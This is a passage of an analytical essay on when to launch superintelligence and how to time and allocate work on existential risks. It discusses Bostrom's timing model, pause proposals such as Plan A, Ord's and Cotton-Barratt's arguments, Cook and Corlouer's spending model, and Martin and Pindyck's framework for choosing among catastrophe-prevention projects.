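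### Why threatened actors launch too early

The right *m* for humanity is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe. A government may care more about its own survival, and a nuclear war could destroy it without wiping out humanity. Even in fairly peaceful times, it might put its own chance of being destroyed at 1 percent a year. It would then launch at a 9 percent risk of misalignment, although everyone else would be better off if it waited until the risk was 1 percent.

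Fear of a rival makes the difference much larger. Suppose a government thinks an enemy has a 10 percent chance each year of building superintelligence first, and regards that outcome as no better than extinction. If *k* is 10 percent, the government should launch at a 50 percent risk under the rule. It is judging its own interests correctly, so better information about misalignment may not change its decision.

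Publishing a safety technique can make humanity safer even if it leads a government to launch sooner. If a technique cuts the risk from 15 to 5 percent, a government that accepts 9 percent will launch immediately. Without the technique, it would have launched about five years later, at 9 percent. Publishing does harm only if something would have stopped the launch in those five years, such as a treaty or an easing of the threat.

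### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Some critics of AI companies compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. Bostrom thinks it is more like operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. Around 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence might cure both.

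His first calculation allows only two options, launching now or never. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97 percent

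The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while the AI becomes safer. The table shows how long they should wait to maximise their life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
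| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the initial risk is 50 percent, the wait is longest when the rate of progress is 10 percent, an intermediate value. If progress is much slower, people gain little by waiting, and if it is much faster, they do not have to wait long.

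These delays are short mainly because Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as background danger. An average of 40 years left corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, nearly all from ordinary causes. Putting that rate into the deployment rule, with a small correction for deaths after the launch, gives a threshold of about 19 percent when AI risk falls by 10 percent a year. Somebody who cared only about extinction, with *m* at 0.1 percent, would wait until the risk was about 1 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk, the wait is 8 months under Bostrom's calculation and 29 years if only extinction counts.

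Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the minimisation of existential risk for future work, so the paper does not argue that haste minimises that risk. He also notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

### Reaching capability quickly, then pausing

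Bostrom calculates that for a 20 percent initial risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years if people discount future years of life by 3 percent annually. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait drops to zero. People who value their first extra decades of life more than their last would wait about a year.

Bostrom's practical advice depends more on the timing of safety progress. Researchers cannot test a system that does not exist yet, so he expects a burst of progress once they have one ready to launch. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning build the system quickly, then pause before launching it. In his main scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause is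 about four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent.

In some versions of the model, speeding up development to reach this productive period sooner is worthwhile. If a launchable system would normally take five more years and the initial risk is 20 percent, the best course in the model is to skip those five years, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

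Much of this result follows from the assumed schedule. Most of the recommended pauses last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which is when Bostrom assumed progress would slow. The model is good evidence that a pause is most valuable while safety work is going fastest, but it isn't evidence about when that will be, or that the fast period will last months rather than decades.

A fixed date is also a poor plan if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models a series of imperfect safety tests in which people can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduced the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortened the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly increased the risk. The benefit depends on people being willing to delay after a bad result, which is doubtful in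 a race.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

The most common objection is that a failed operation kills one patient, who chose to have it, while a failed launch kills everyone and prevents all later generations. In comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. If they had, humanity might have died out long ago.

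Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a more plausible morality, but worth working out separately. He added that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than everyone who might ever live. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

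Even a small concern for future people changes the results greatly. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's model and assumed that living people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the wait increased from 8 months to 11 years. Living people would still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 percent. Since many people make larger sacrifices for their children, this result is a strong reason not to treat the short delays as advice for society.

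The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation ignores much of what living people want, such as a future for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He accepted that a wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He thinks a launch should require the informed agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom holds that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a surgeon can explain the odds before the patient decides. That argument defends the analysis, but it doesn't defend a company that uses the analysis to justify launching without asking anyone.

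Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected share of people killed. On that reading, the first calculation would justify killing 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent very long lives. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when average life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include reasons for more caution. He also thought that killing people by lottery could be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers were the same.

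The case for hurrying requires widely shared treatments as well as an aligned AI. If only 3,000 billionaires received the 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

It also requires that nothing else could lengthen people's lives. Several commenters suggested medicine that slows ageing, or preserving the dead at low temperatures until doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a later launch. He wrote that if people became safe individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

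### The case for delay

People who want to delay superintelligence mostly think that the present risk is high and that time would reduce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. The paper acknowledges that this would impose costs on industry, give up the American lead in AI and risk leaking secrets during inspections, but predicts that a race would be worse.

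In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a more detailed proposal, *AI 2040*. Its scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current path does not provide it. He and his colleagues also want time to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Delay "gives society more time to prepare", he says in Axios' *First look*.

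The two governments would not have to trust each other. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that they would move nearly all advanced AI chips into data centres that both could inspect. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to build superintelligence secretly with the rest.

In the mid-2030s, developers would pause once AI was about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use huge numbers of them for alignment research. Like Bostrom, the planners want to pause when there is a capable system to study and use. But they expect the research to take most of a decade, while in his main scenario the fastest progress ends after 1.3 years.

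Supporters of Plan A also worry about going too slowly. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret projects easier. He adds that during a delay the risk from AI falls while the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers grow, until waiting longer does more harm than good. He thinks this point is "decades and not centuries" away.

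Some participants in the discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario wanted more time. One suggested restricting the supply of chips instead of algorithms, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another thought alignment would be so hard that humanity should first find ways to make people more intelligent. Kokotajlo said a longer shutdown was a serious option and might be better than Plan A, but he doubted that intelligence enhancement could reach most people within 60 years.

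A delay can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Plan A slows software progress but lets the number of chips grow. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, total computing power would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Companies would also publish algorithms that nobody was allowed to use. The paper warns that if the agreement collapsed, a single secret project could use this computing power and these algorithms to reach superintelligence within a week.

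The deployment rule can include such a collapse. If *h* is the yearly chance that the agreement fails, and *b* is the chance of catastrophe in the race that follows, the threshold becomes

*q* = (*m* + *hb*) / (*m* + *h* + *k*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agreement has a 5 percent chance of failing each year and that the race afterwards would be fatal half the time. With *m* = 0.1 percent and *k* = 10 percent as before, the threshold rises from 1 to 17 percent. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the best delay shrinks from 39 years to about 11. So people who think superintelligence is very dangerous can reasonably prefer a delay of one decade to one of four if they expect the agreement to be fragile.

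Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, a temporary ban might become permanent, or enforcement might lead towards totalitarian rule. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse another when they needed it. He is less worried about a leading developer pausing to use its lead for safety work, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that such leads now last only a few months, so a pause of several years would need an agreement between companies or governments.

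Preparing for a pause is less controversial than starting one. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who agrees with Bostrom that developers should move quickly for now can also support this, since a late pause is possible only if the means of pausing already exist.

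### What each side assumes about *m* and *k*

Most of the disagreement about *m* is about whose losses count. The next table keeps *k* at 10 percent a year and assumes that aligned AI removes all of the danger in question. The third row is an exception, because it assumes that a few people would still die each year after the launch, as in Bostrom's calculation.

| Danger counted during the wait | *m* | Risk of misalignment at which to launch |
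|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, at about Ord's rate | 0.1% a year | 1% |
| Destruction of one threatened country | 1% a year | 9% |
| Deaths of living people from all causes | 2.5% a year | 19% |
| Victory of a hostile rival | 10% a year | 50% |

Better forecasts would not settle these differences. Two people who agree on every probability could still choose launch dates decades apart if one is trying to save humanity's future and the other is trying to save the people alive today.

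Disagreements about *k* are more factual, but the evidence is poor. Researchers can measure how often today's models misbehave in tests, but not how fast the risk from a future superintelligence is falling. In Bostrom's main scenario, progress slows to 5 percent a year soon after a launchable system exists. Plan A relies on AI researchers to keep progress fast for years, and those who want a much longer delay expect the important progress to come later still. If several of the most productive years of safety research would come after Bostrom's 1.3-year pause, that pause would be much too short even by his own standard.

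When people can choose the date and aligned AI would remove all the other risks, the best chance of success depends only on the initial risk from AI and the ratio of the background hazard, *m*, to the speed of safety progress, *k*. Halving the hazard therefore improves that chance as much as doubling the speed of safety progress. If the initial risk is 50 percent, *m* is 0.1 percent a year and *k* is 10 percent a year, the best chance of success is 95.2 percent, and either change raises it to 97.2 percent. Halving the hazard lengthens the best wait from 39 years to 46, while doubling the speed of safety progress shortens it to 23.

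Work on pandemics and nuclear war therefore looks more valuable here than in the exposure model, where it made little difference if an aligned AI was going to arrive in year 10 and remove the other risks. This work makes it safer to delay the launch, but that advantage exists only if somebody can delay it. If competition forces a launch in year 10 whatever the risk, reducing the other dangers doesn't allow more time for alignment.

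## Which work has to come before the shared solution

If an aligned superintelligence would remove most of the other risks, a funder could save money and effort by paying only for alignment now and leaving those risks to the AI. But some of the other work may be too late if it waits until the AI can help.

### The argument for deferral

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe and then criticise the argument for working only on alignment now and leaving other problems until later. According to this argument, many of those problems, such as who may claim resources in space, will arise only after someone has built superintelligence. If the superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them.

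They accept this for some kinds of work. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand helps only in the years before that happens. After that, the AI's discoveries will far outnumber the chemist's.

An aligned AI might also fail to solve the other problems, which would make the spillover share smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on timing and argue that even a very capable AI could arrive too late for some of these problems.

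### Why some work cannot wait

People in a government or an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country before AI is able to prevent it. They would then control a later superintelligence, so it could not simply restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI alone, since AI systems could take over more easily with the help of people who already have some power.

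Some opportunities to address a problem close long before the problem arrives. Governments are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly sixty years. A rule from 2027 could therefore still apply when companies begin to mine asteroids. But it might not survive once breaking it became hugely profitable, so early rules are most valuable when they come with a way to enforce them.

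Institutions and people also take time to change. An AI could draft a treaty in a minute, but governments would still have to negotiate and ratify it. Officials who have never studied the subject may be unable to learn enough during a few months of very rapid change. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may take office well before then.

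Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. Suppose the winner of the race to superintelligence would control everything, and a country has a 20 percent chance of winning. The country should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources, because having nothing would be terrible and having everything is not five times as good as having a fifth. Its rivals can reason the same way, so they could all agree to share. Once one has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The winner might also break an earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making these commitments credible is very challenging.

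Early work can also determine who gets help from AI, and when. British and American civil servants in sensitive areas have had trouble using the best publicly available models. Changing the purchasing and security rules might let governments get good advice from AI months earlier, which could matter a great deal if a decade's worth of progress happens in one year.

Someone also has to direct the AI towards the postponed problems. The interviewer Robert Wiblin notes that AI companies say they will redirect AI labour to alignment and security when the time comes, but that none has committed a particular share of it. A funder who leaves biodefence to future AI is relying on companies to use expensive computing power for it while they are racing each other.

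### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, because both will probably come late. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in each.

*Which questions can't we punt?* (2026) proposes that AI strategy researchers assume a question about the later stages can wait unless they have a particular reason to think otherwise. The reasoning is that AI will eventually increase research on such questions a hundredfold or more, so a paper written today would add very little. The essay's guess is that this increase is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

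It would postpone questions such as how to divide up galaxies and what laws should govern life alongside superintelligent agents. It would also postpone much of the work on aligning very advanced superintelligence, and concentrate on making earlier systems safe enough to help with that work. This almost reverses the original argument for deferral, which held that only alignment could not wait. The two positions are compatible if "alignment" in the original argument means aligning the first systems that can do useful research.

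The essay still recommends a quick first attempt at most postponed questions, in case AI's help does not come. That seems right, especially for questions about what to build. AI can speed up thinking the most, while construction, training and negotiation will probably remain slower.

### A test for funders

These arguments suggest a test. Suppose useful AI help arrives in year *T*, the job then takes *L* years even with that help, and people need the result by year *D*. Waiting is safe if

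*T* + *L* ≤ *D*

provided that the opportunity is still open in year *T* and somebody uses the AI for the job. Nobody knows these dates, so the funder has to estimate *a*, the chance that all the conditions hold and later work makes today's work redundant. Work done now then keeps a fraction 1 − *a* of the value it would have if no help were coming.

Ord used this kind of discount when discussing the 2026 essay. If *a* is 50 percent, early work loses half its value, and if *a* is 90 percent, it loses nine-tenths. Losing half often isn't enough to change the choice of project, because a person's best project in one field may be several times as good as their best in another. Ord thinks people can seldom be more than 90 percent confident that AI will do a huge amount of work on a problem in time. For example, outsiders may lack access to the best systems, or AI may become good at engineering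 well before it is good at philosophy.

The next table applies the test to three fields. The values of *a* are guesses.

| Work | *a* | Value that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for antiviral drugs by hand | 90% | 10% |
| Installing air filters and building up stockpiles | 20% | 80% |
| Designing better equipment for inspecting warheads | 70% | 30% |
| Negotiating arms limits before anyone has superintelligence | 10% | 90% |
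| Building spacecraft to deflect asteroids | 90% | 10% |

Pandemic defences differ from one another as much as they differ from work in the other fields. Suppose that fitting filters in most public buildings would take eight years without AI and five years with it, and that the AI will be available in year 10. A funder who starts now would finish in year 8, while one who waits for the AI would finish in year 15. At Ord's average rate for engineered pandemics, the chance of an existential catastrophe during those seven extra years is about 0.24 percent, and the filters might remove part of that risk.

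Political work on nuclear arms control has to come before the shared solution, though work on the equipment can wait. A war could break out before the solution arrives, and rival governments may be most willing to accept limits while each still fears losing the race. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that relations between great powers could be especially dangerous just before superintelligence, and that the danger might pass once one country has a decisive advantage or AI helps several countries reach a stable settlement. Negotiators and inspectors also take years to train, so a funder who lets the field shrink now could not quickly rebuild it.

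Asteroid deflection comes closest to fully passing the test. By Ord's estimates, all natural risks together carry less than a 0.001 percent chance of existential catastrophe over the same seven years, less than 1/300 of the chance from engineered pandemics. No rival will take away the chance to do this work later, and a better spacecraft designed in fifteen years would probably still be in time. Telescope surveys are an exception because they have to wait for objects to come into view, and AI cannot speed that up. If a survey found a large asteroid due to hit in twelve years, *D* would be 12 and the deflection work could no longer wait.

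The discount has to be applied to an ordinary estimate of the work's value. In the table, negotiating arms limits keeps 90 percent of its value, but if the talks have almost no chance of success, that value is very small even before the discount.

### Ord's case for building capacity first

The question of when to do risk-reducing work is older than the current debate about AI assistance. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that an hour of work can be worth ten times more or less depending on when someone does it.

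One reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less people know about what form it will take or how to prevent it. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe might later discover that another part of the problem was more important, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the part they worked on anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

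Other kinds of work are better done early. Course setting means finding out whether people are working on the right problem, and they waste more work the longer they go in a wrong direction. Self-improvement includes education and better-run organisations, whose benefits last for years. Growth means using work now to produce more work later. Money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, but Ord thought that an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He warned that recruiting too quickly could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

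Serial depth is a reason to start some research early. If a safety problem has many stages that each depend on the one before, a large team that starts late may not finish in time, just as extra builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure of this reason, because examples from business suggested that starting a couple of years ahead was usually enough.

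Ord concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later. Some early research would still be useful, mainly to establish whether a risk was credible and to attract academics. This advice assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median estimate of when there would be a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, so he expected most of the AI risk to be 25 to 35 years away.

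Twelve years later, a forum editor republished the essay and asked whether people had followed the right course. One reader replied that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had several times drawn people and money away from projects that were helping it grow. This is one person's impression, but evidence of this kind is relevant to Ord's advice.

### Cotton-Barratt's case for early risks

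Ord's argument has an important exception for risks that might come soon. Many people will be able to work on a risk that comes in fifty years, but only people working now can do anything about one that comes in five. Cotton-Barratt (2015) therefore argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should favour risks that might come early.

His main example compares an early and a late version of the same problem. In the early version, AI with roughly human-level general intelligence arrives between 2015 and 2035, and in the late version it arrives in the fifty years after that. Safety work for the two may differ, because people preparing for early AI have to make assumptions about its design and solve particular problems, while people preparing for late AI can recruit and train others.

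The value *v* of a little extra work on either version is the chance *p* that humanity will face it, multiplied by the chance *m* that the extra work solves it:

*v* = *p* × *m*

To estimate *m*, Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In that case, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success, so one extra year of work is worth ten times as much in a field a tenth of the size. If *r* is all the relevant work that people will do before they need the solution, and *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, then *m* is proportional to *n*/*r*. Dividing the value of early-AI work by the value of late-AI work gives

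*v*(early)/*v*(late) = *p*(early)/*p*(late) × *n*(early)/*n*(late) × *r*(late)/*r*(early)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI, compared with late AI | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to early AI, compared with late AI | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work for late AI, compared with early AI | 10 | 1.4–30 |

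The medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI. This was true even though early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely, because far less work would be done in time.

The ranges are wide enough to favour either kind of work. Using the lowest estimate of every ratio gives 0.12, which makes late-AI work about eight times as valuable as early-AI work, while using the highest gives 153 in favour of early-AI work. The calculation is therefore weaker evidence for the factor of three than for the claim that a low probability does not settle the question.

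The first model also assumes that work today does not attract more work later, which is the benefit Ord emphasised. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes the opposite extreme, that a 1 percent increase in all the work so far leads to a 1 percent increase at every later date. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done on each version. The median estimate was three times as much for late AI, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so late-AI work is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models, which would make the two kinds of work similar in value. He thought people were probably neglecting the early version, partly because few want to spend twenty years on something that will most likely look like a waste of time.

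The same method can compare different risks, such as pandemics and AI, as long as *p* allows for the chance that another catastrophe, or a shared solution, comes first.

### How fast to spend money

A funder can save money as well as choose between projects. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated how much of its capital a funder should spend each year to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) most likely to go well. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work.

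In the model, one funder controls all the money donors have set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion. Each year it spends some on safety research and some on gaining influence over how AI develops, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared people are when AGI arrives. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, much more in the middle and little again near the top. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, given when AGI might arrive.

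Saving is attractive because the capital grows, initially by 20 percent a year. Spending everything at once would also be wasteful, since doubling a year's research budget produces only 23 percent more progress that year. But AGI may arrive while most of the money is unspent. The table shows the best average annual spending for 2022–2030 as a share of capital. It gives ranges for the hard cases because Cook and Corlouer report slightly different figures for them in different places.

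| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Donors were spending at most 3 percent a year at the time, less than in any of these cases. The expected date of AGI has the largest effect on how fast to spend. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close, but more saving if it is decades away. This is probably because a funder with a hard problem and plenty of time can save enough money to reach the steep part of the success curve.

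A higher chance of some other catastrophe and a larger starting fund also favour spending sooner. Slower growth of the capital favours spending more slowly, though still faster than donors were spending. Clear warning that AGI was about to arrive would raise the model's measure of success by 36 percent if it let the funder spend 10 percent of its money in the last six months.

How much the spending schedule matters depends on how hard the problem is and when AGI is expected. The best schedule improves the result by 39 percent over spending 4 percent a year if the problem is of medium difficulty and AGI is expected around 2030. If the problem is hard and AGI is expected around 2050, the improvement is under 2 percent, so a funder who expects that future need not worry much about the exact rate.

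The model has about forty inputs, and Cook spent only around five minutes thinking about some of them. Cook and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is that it hardly accounts for research by people the funder does not pay. They also assumed that money grows smoothly. Their estimate of the wealth available to effective altruism included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, more than half the total, and his company FTX collapsed less than a month after they published. The risk of losing savings is another reason to spend sooner, and the model would have to treat it as a higher discount rate.

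### The same advice on the timelines of 2026

Forecasts now put advanced AI much sooner than those Ord used in 2014. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He gives an 80 percent chance that such AI takes between 3 and 100 years to arrive, and about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five. Kokotajlo's median is 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

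This strengthens Cotton-Barratt's conclusion. If the line between early and late AI moves to 2038, the two are about equally likely under Ord's forecast. If the other estimates stay the same, early-AI work is now more valuable than late-AI work in both models, by a factor of 15 in the first and 3 in the second. But the other estimates have probably changed, since many more people now prepare for early AI. The advantage in the first model would disappear if early AI received one and a half times as much work as late AI, rather than the tenth that the model assumes.

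Cook and Corlouer's figures also support spending fast. Ord's median is 12 years from 2026, which falls between the 8 and 18 years that their first two columns represented in 2022. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best spending rate would therefore now be between 12 and 30 percent a year, perhaps a little over 20. A funder who shares Kokotajlo's median has less time than in any of Cook and Corlouer's cases. However, Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on very short notice, because building organisations and training researchers takes time. It therefore thinks people who can do research or policy work immediately should focus on the next few years, while money for preventing an AI takeover may achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated nearer 2035.

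Ord's advice on growth needs the most revision, although he still defends part of it. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that AI transforms the world before then, the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value, and a good book may easily be valuable enough to be worth writing despite that discount. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, while people who already work on AI risk may do too little work that takes years to have an effect.

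Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in a comment on Ord's essay. He sees a 50 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and thinks most people should prepare for short timelines even if they are uncertain. His reasons are that fewer people are working on futures where AI comes soon, those futures are more dangerous, and research aimed at them usually remains useful if AI comes later.

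A 2026 post by the blogger tlevin on Multiplier shows how much this depends on the value of acting early. tlevin considers someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40 percent more effective until 2036. Greenblatt had guessed that 15 percent of the important decisions about AI would come before 2029 and 45 percent between 2029 and 2036. On those figures the degree is worthwhile, because the student misses 15 percent of the decisions but gains 40 percent of 45, or 18. tlevin then counts work before 2029 three times as heavily, because so few people are doing it, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. The student now misses 44 percent of the weighted total and gains only 17, so the degree is a mistake. The factor of three is a rough guess, adapted from a survey that asked a slightly different question.

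Short timelines do not make all early work more urgent. In the example of air filters, a funder who started now would finish seven years sooner than one who waited for AI to arrive in year 10. If AI arrived in year 4 instead, half of the eight-year project would be complete by then, and AI would cut the remaining four years of work to two and a half. The early funder would finish in year 6.5 and the late one in year 9, a difference of only two and a half years. A funder who expects AI soon should therefore prefer defences that work within a year or two, such as stockpiles of masks, over building programmes that would be only half finished when it arrives.

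## Choosing several risks to reduce from one budget

A funder who can afford several projects has to choose a set of them, and a government also has to decide how large the set should be. The best set can leave out the project that would rank first by itself, even if the catastrophes are unrelated, because very expensive projects change how much other projects are worth.

### Catastrophes that make society poorer

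*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models this problem economically. Consumption, meaning everything people buy and use, grows steadily, but catastrophes strike at random and permanently reduce it. Catastrophes come in several types, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism, and each type can strike repeatedly. Society can prevent all catastrophes of one type by paying a permanent tax on consumption.

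Willingness to pay, *w*, is the largest fraction of consumption that society would give up forever to avert one type of catastrophe. The actual cost is the tax, *τ*. If there were only one type, society should avert it whenever *w* is larger than *τ*, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The benefit and the burden of the tax depend on risk aversion, *η*, which measures how much more a dollar matters to people when they are poorer. Halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them if *η* is 2, and sixteen times as valuable if *η* is 4. Economists commonly use values between 2 and 5. A more risk-averse society will pay more to avoid a rare, severe loss, but heavy taxes also hurt it more.

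An example shows why projects interact. Suppose *η* is 2 and two catastrophes will certainly happen on the same future date, each halving consumption. Society would give up to 40 percent of its consumption, now and on that date, to avert one of them. To avert both, it would give up to 60 percent, which is less than the 80 percent we would get by doubling the amount for one.

If averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption, either project is worthwhile by itself, but paying for both is worse than paying for only one. With *η* = 2, people's welfare is −1 divided by their consumption, so higher consumption brings it closer to zero. Over the two dates, welfare totals −5 if society averts neither catastrophe, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. A second project adds less than the first because society already expects a richer future. Society also has less left to spend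 after the first project, so a second tax lowers welfare more.

### Benefits add and costs multiply

In the full model, total welfare is negative when *η* is above 1, so the aim is to make its size, *L*, as small as possible. *L* is proportional to 1/*R*, where

*R* = *ρ* − *d*₁ − *d*₂ − ... − *d*ₙ

Here *ρ* depends on economic growth and on how much people discount the future. Each *d* measures the danger from one type of catastrophe, calculated as its yearly rate multiplied by the average proportional increase in *L* when one strikes. For example, if a catastrophe halves consumption once a century on average, and *η* is 2, each one doubles *L*, so *d* = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

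Averting a catastrophe removes its *d* from the formula. The benefit of averting it, *B*, is defined as *d*/*R*, using the value of *R* before society averts anything. These benefits add, so averting several catastrophes divides *L* by 1 plus the sum of their *B*s.

A tax of *τ* leaves people with 1 − *τ* of their consumption, which multiplies *L* by (1 − *τ*)^(1 − *η*). Call this factor 1 + *K*. A second tax takes a share of what the first one left, so the two factors multiply. Society should therefore choose the set of projects with the highest score:

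score = (1 + sum of *B*) / product of (1 + *K*)

If *η* is 2, a score of 1.2 is as good as a permanent 20 percent increase in consumption. *B* and *K* are easy to calculate from willingness to pay, *w*, and cost, *τ*, since *B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − *η*) − 1 and *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1 − *η*) − 1.

The formula gives a test for adding a project. If society is already averting catastrophe 1, averting catastrophe 2 as well improves the score only if

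*B*₂ / *K*₂ > 1 + *B*₁

By itself, the second project would have to pass only the easier test *B*₂/*K*₂ > 1. The more society gains from what it is already doing, the harder the test a new project must pass. If *η* is exactly 1, the projects don't interact, and society can judge each one separately.

### Why choosing the best project first can fail

Martin and Pindyck give an example with one large catastrophe and two smaller, identical ones, where *η* = 2. For the large catastrophe, *K* is 0.5 and *B* is 1, so averting it costs a third of consumption and is worth half. For each smaller catastrophe, *K* is 0.25 and *B* is 0.6, so averting it costs 20 percent of consumption and is worth 37.5 percent.

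| Catastrophes that society averts | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| The large one and one smaller | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Both smaller ones | 1.41 |

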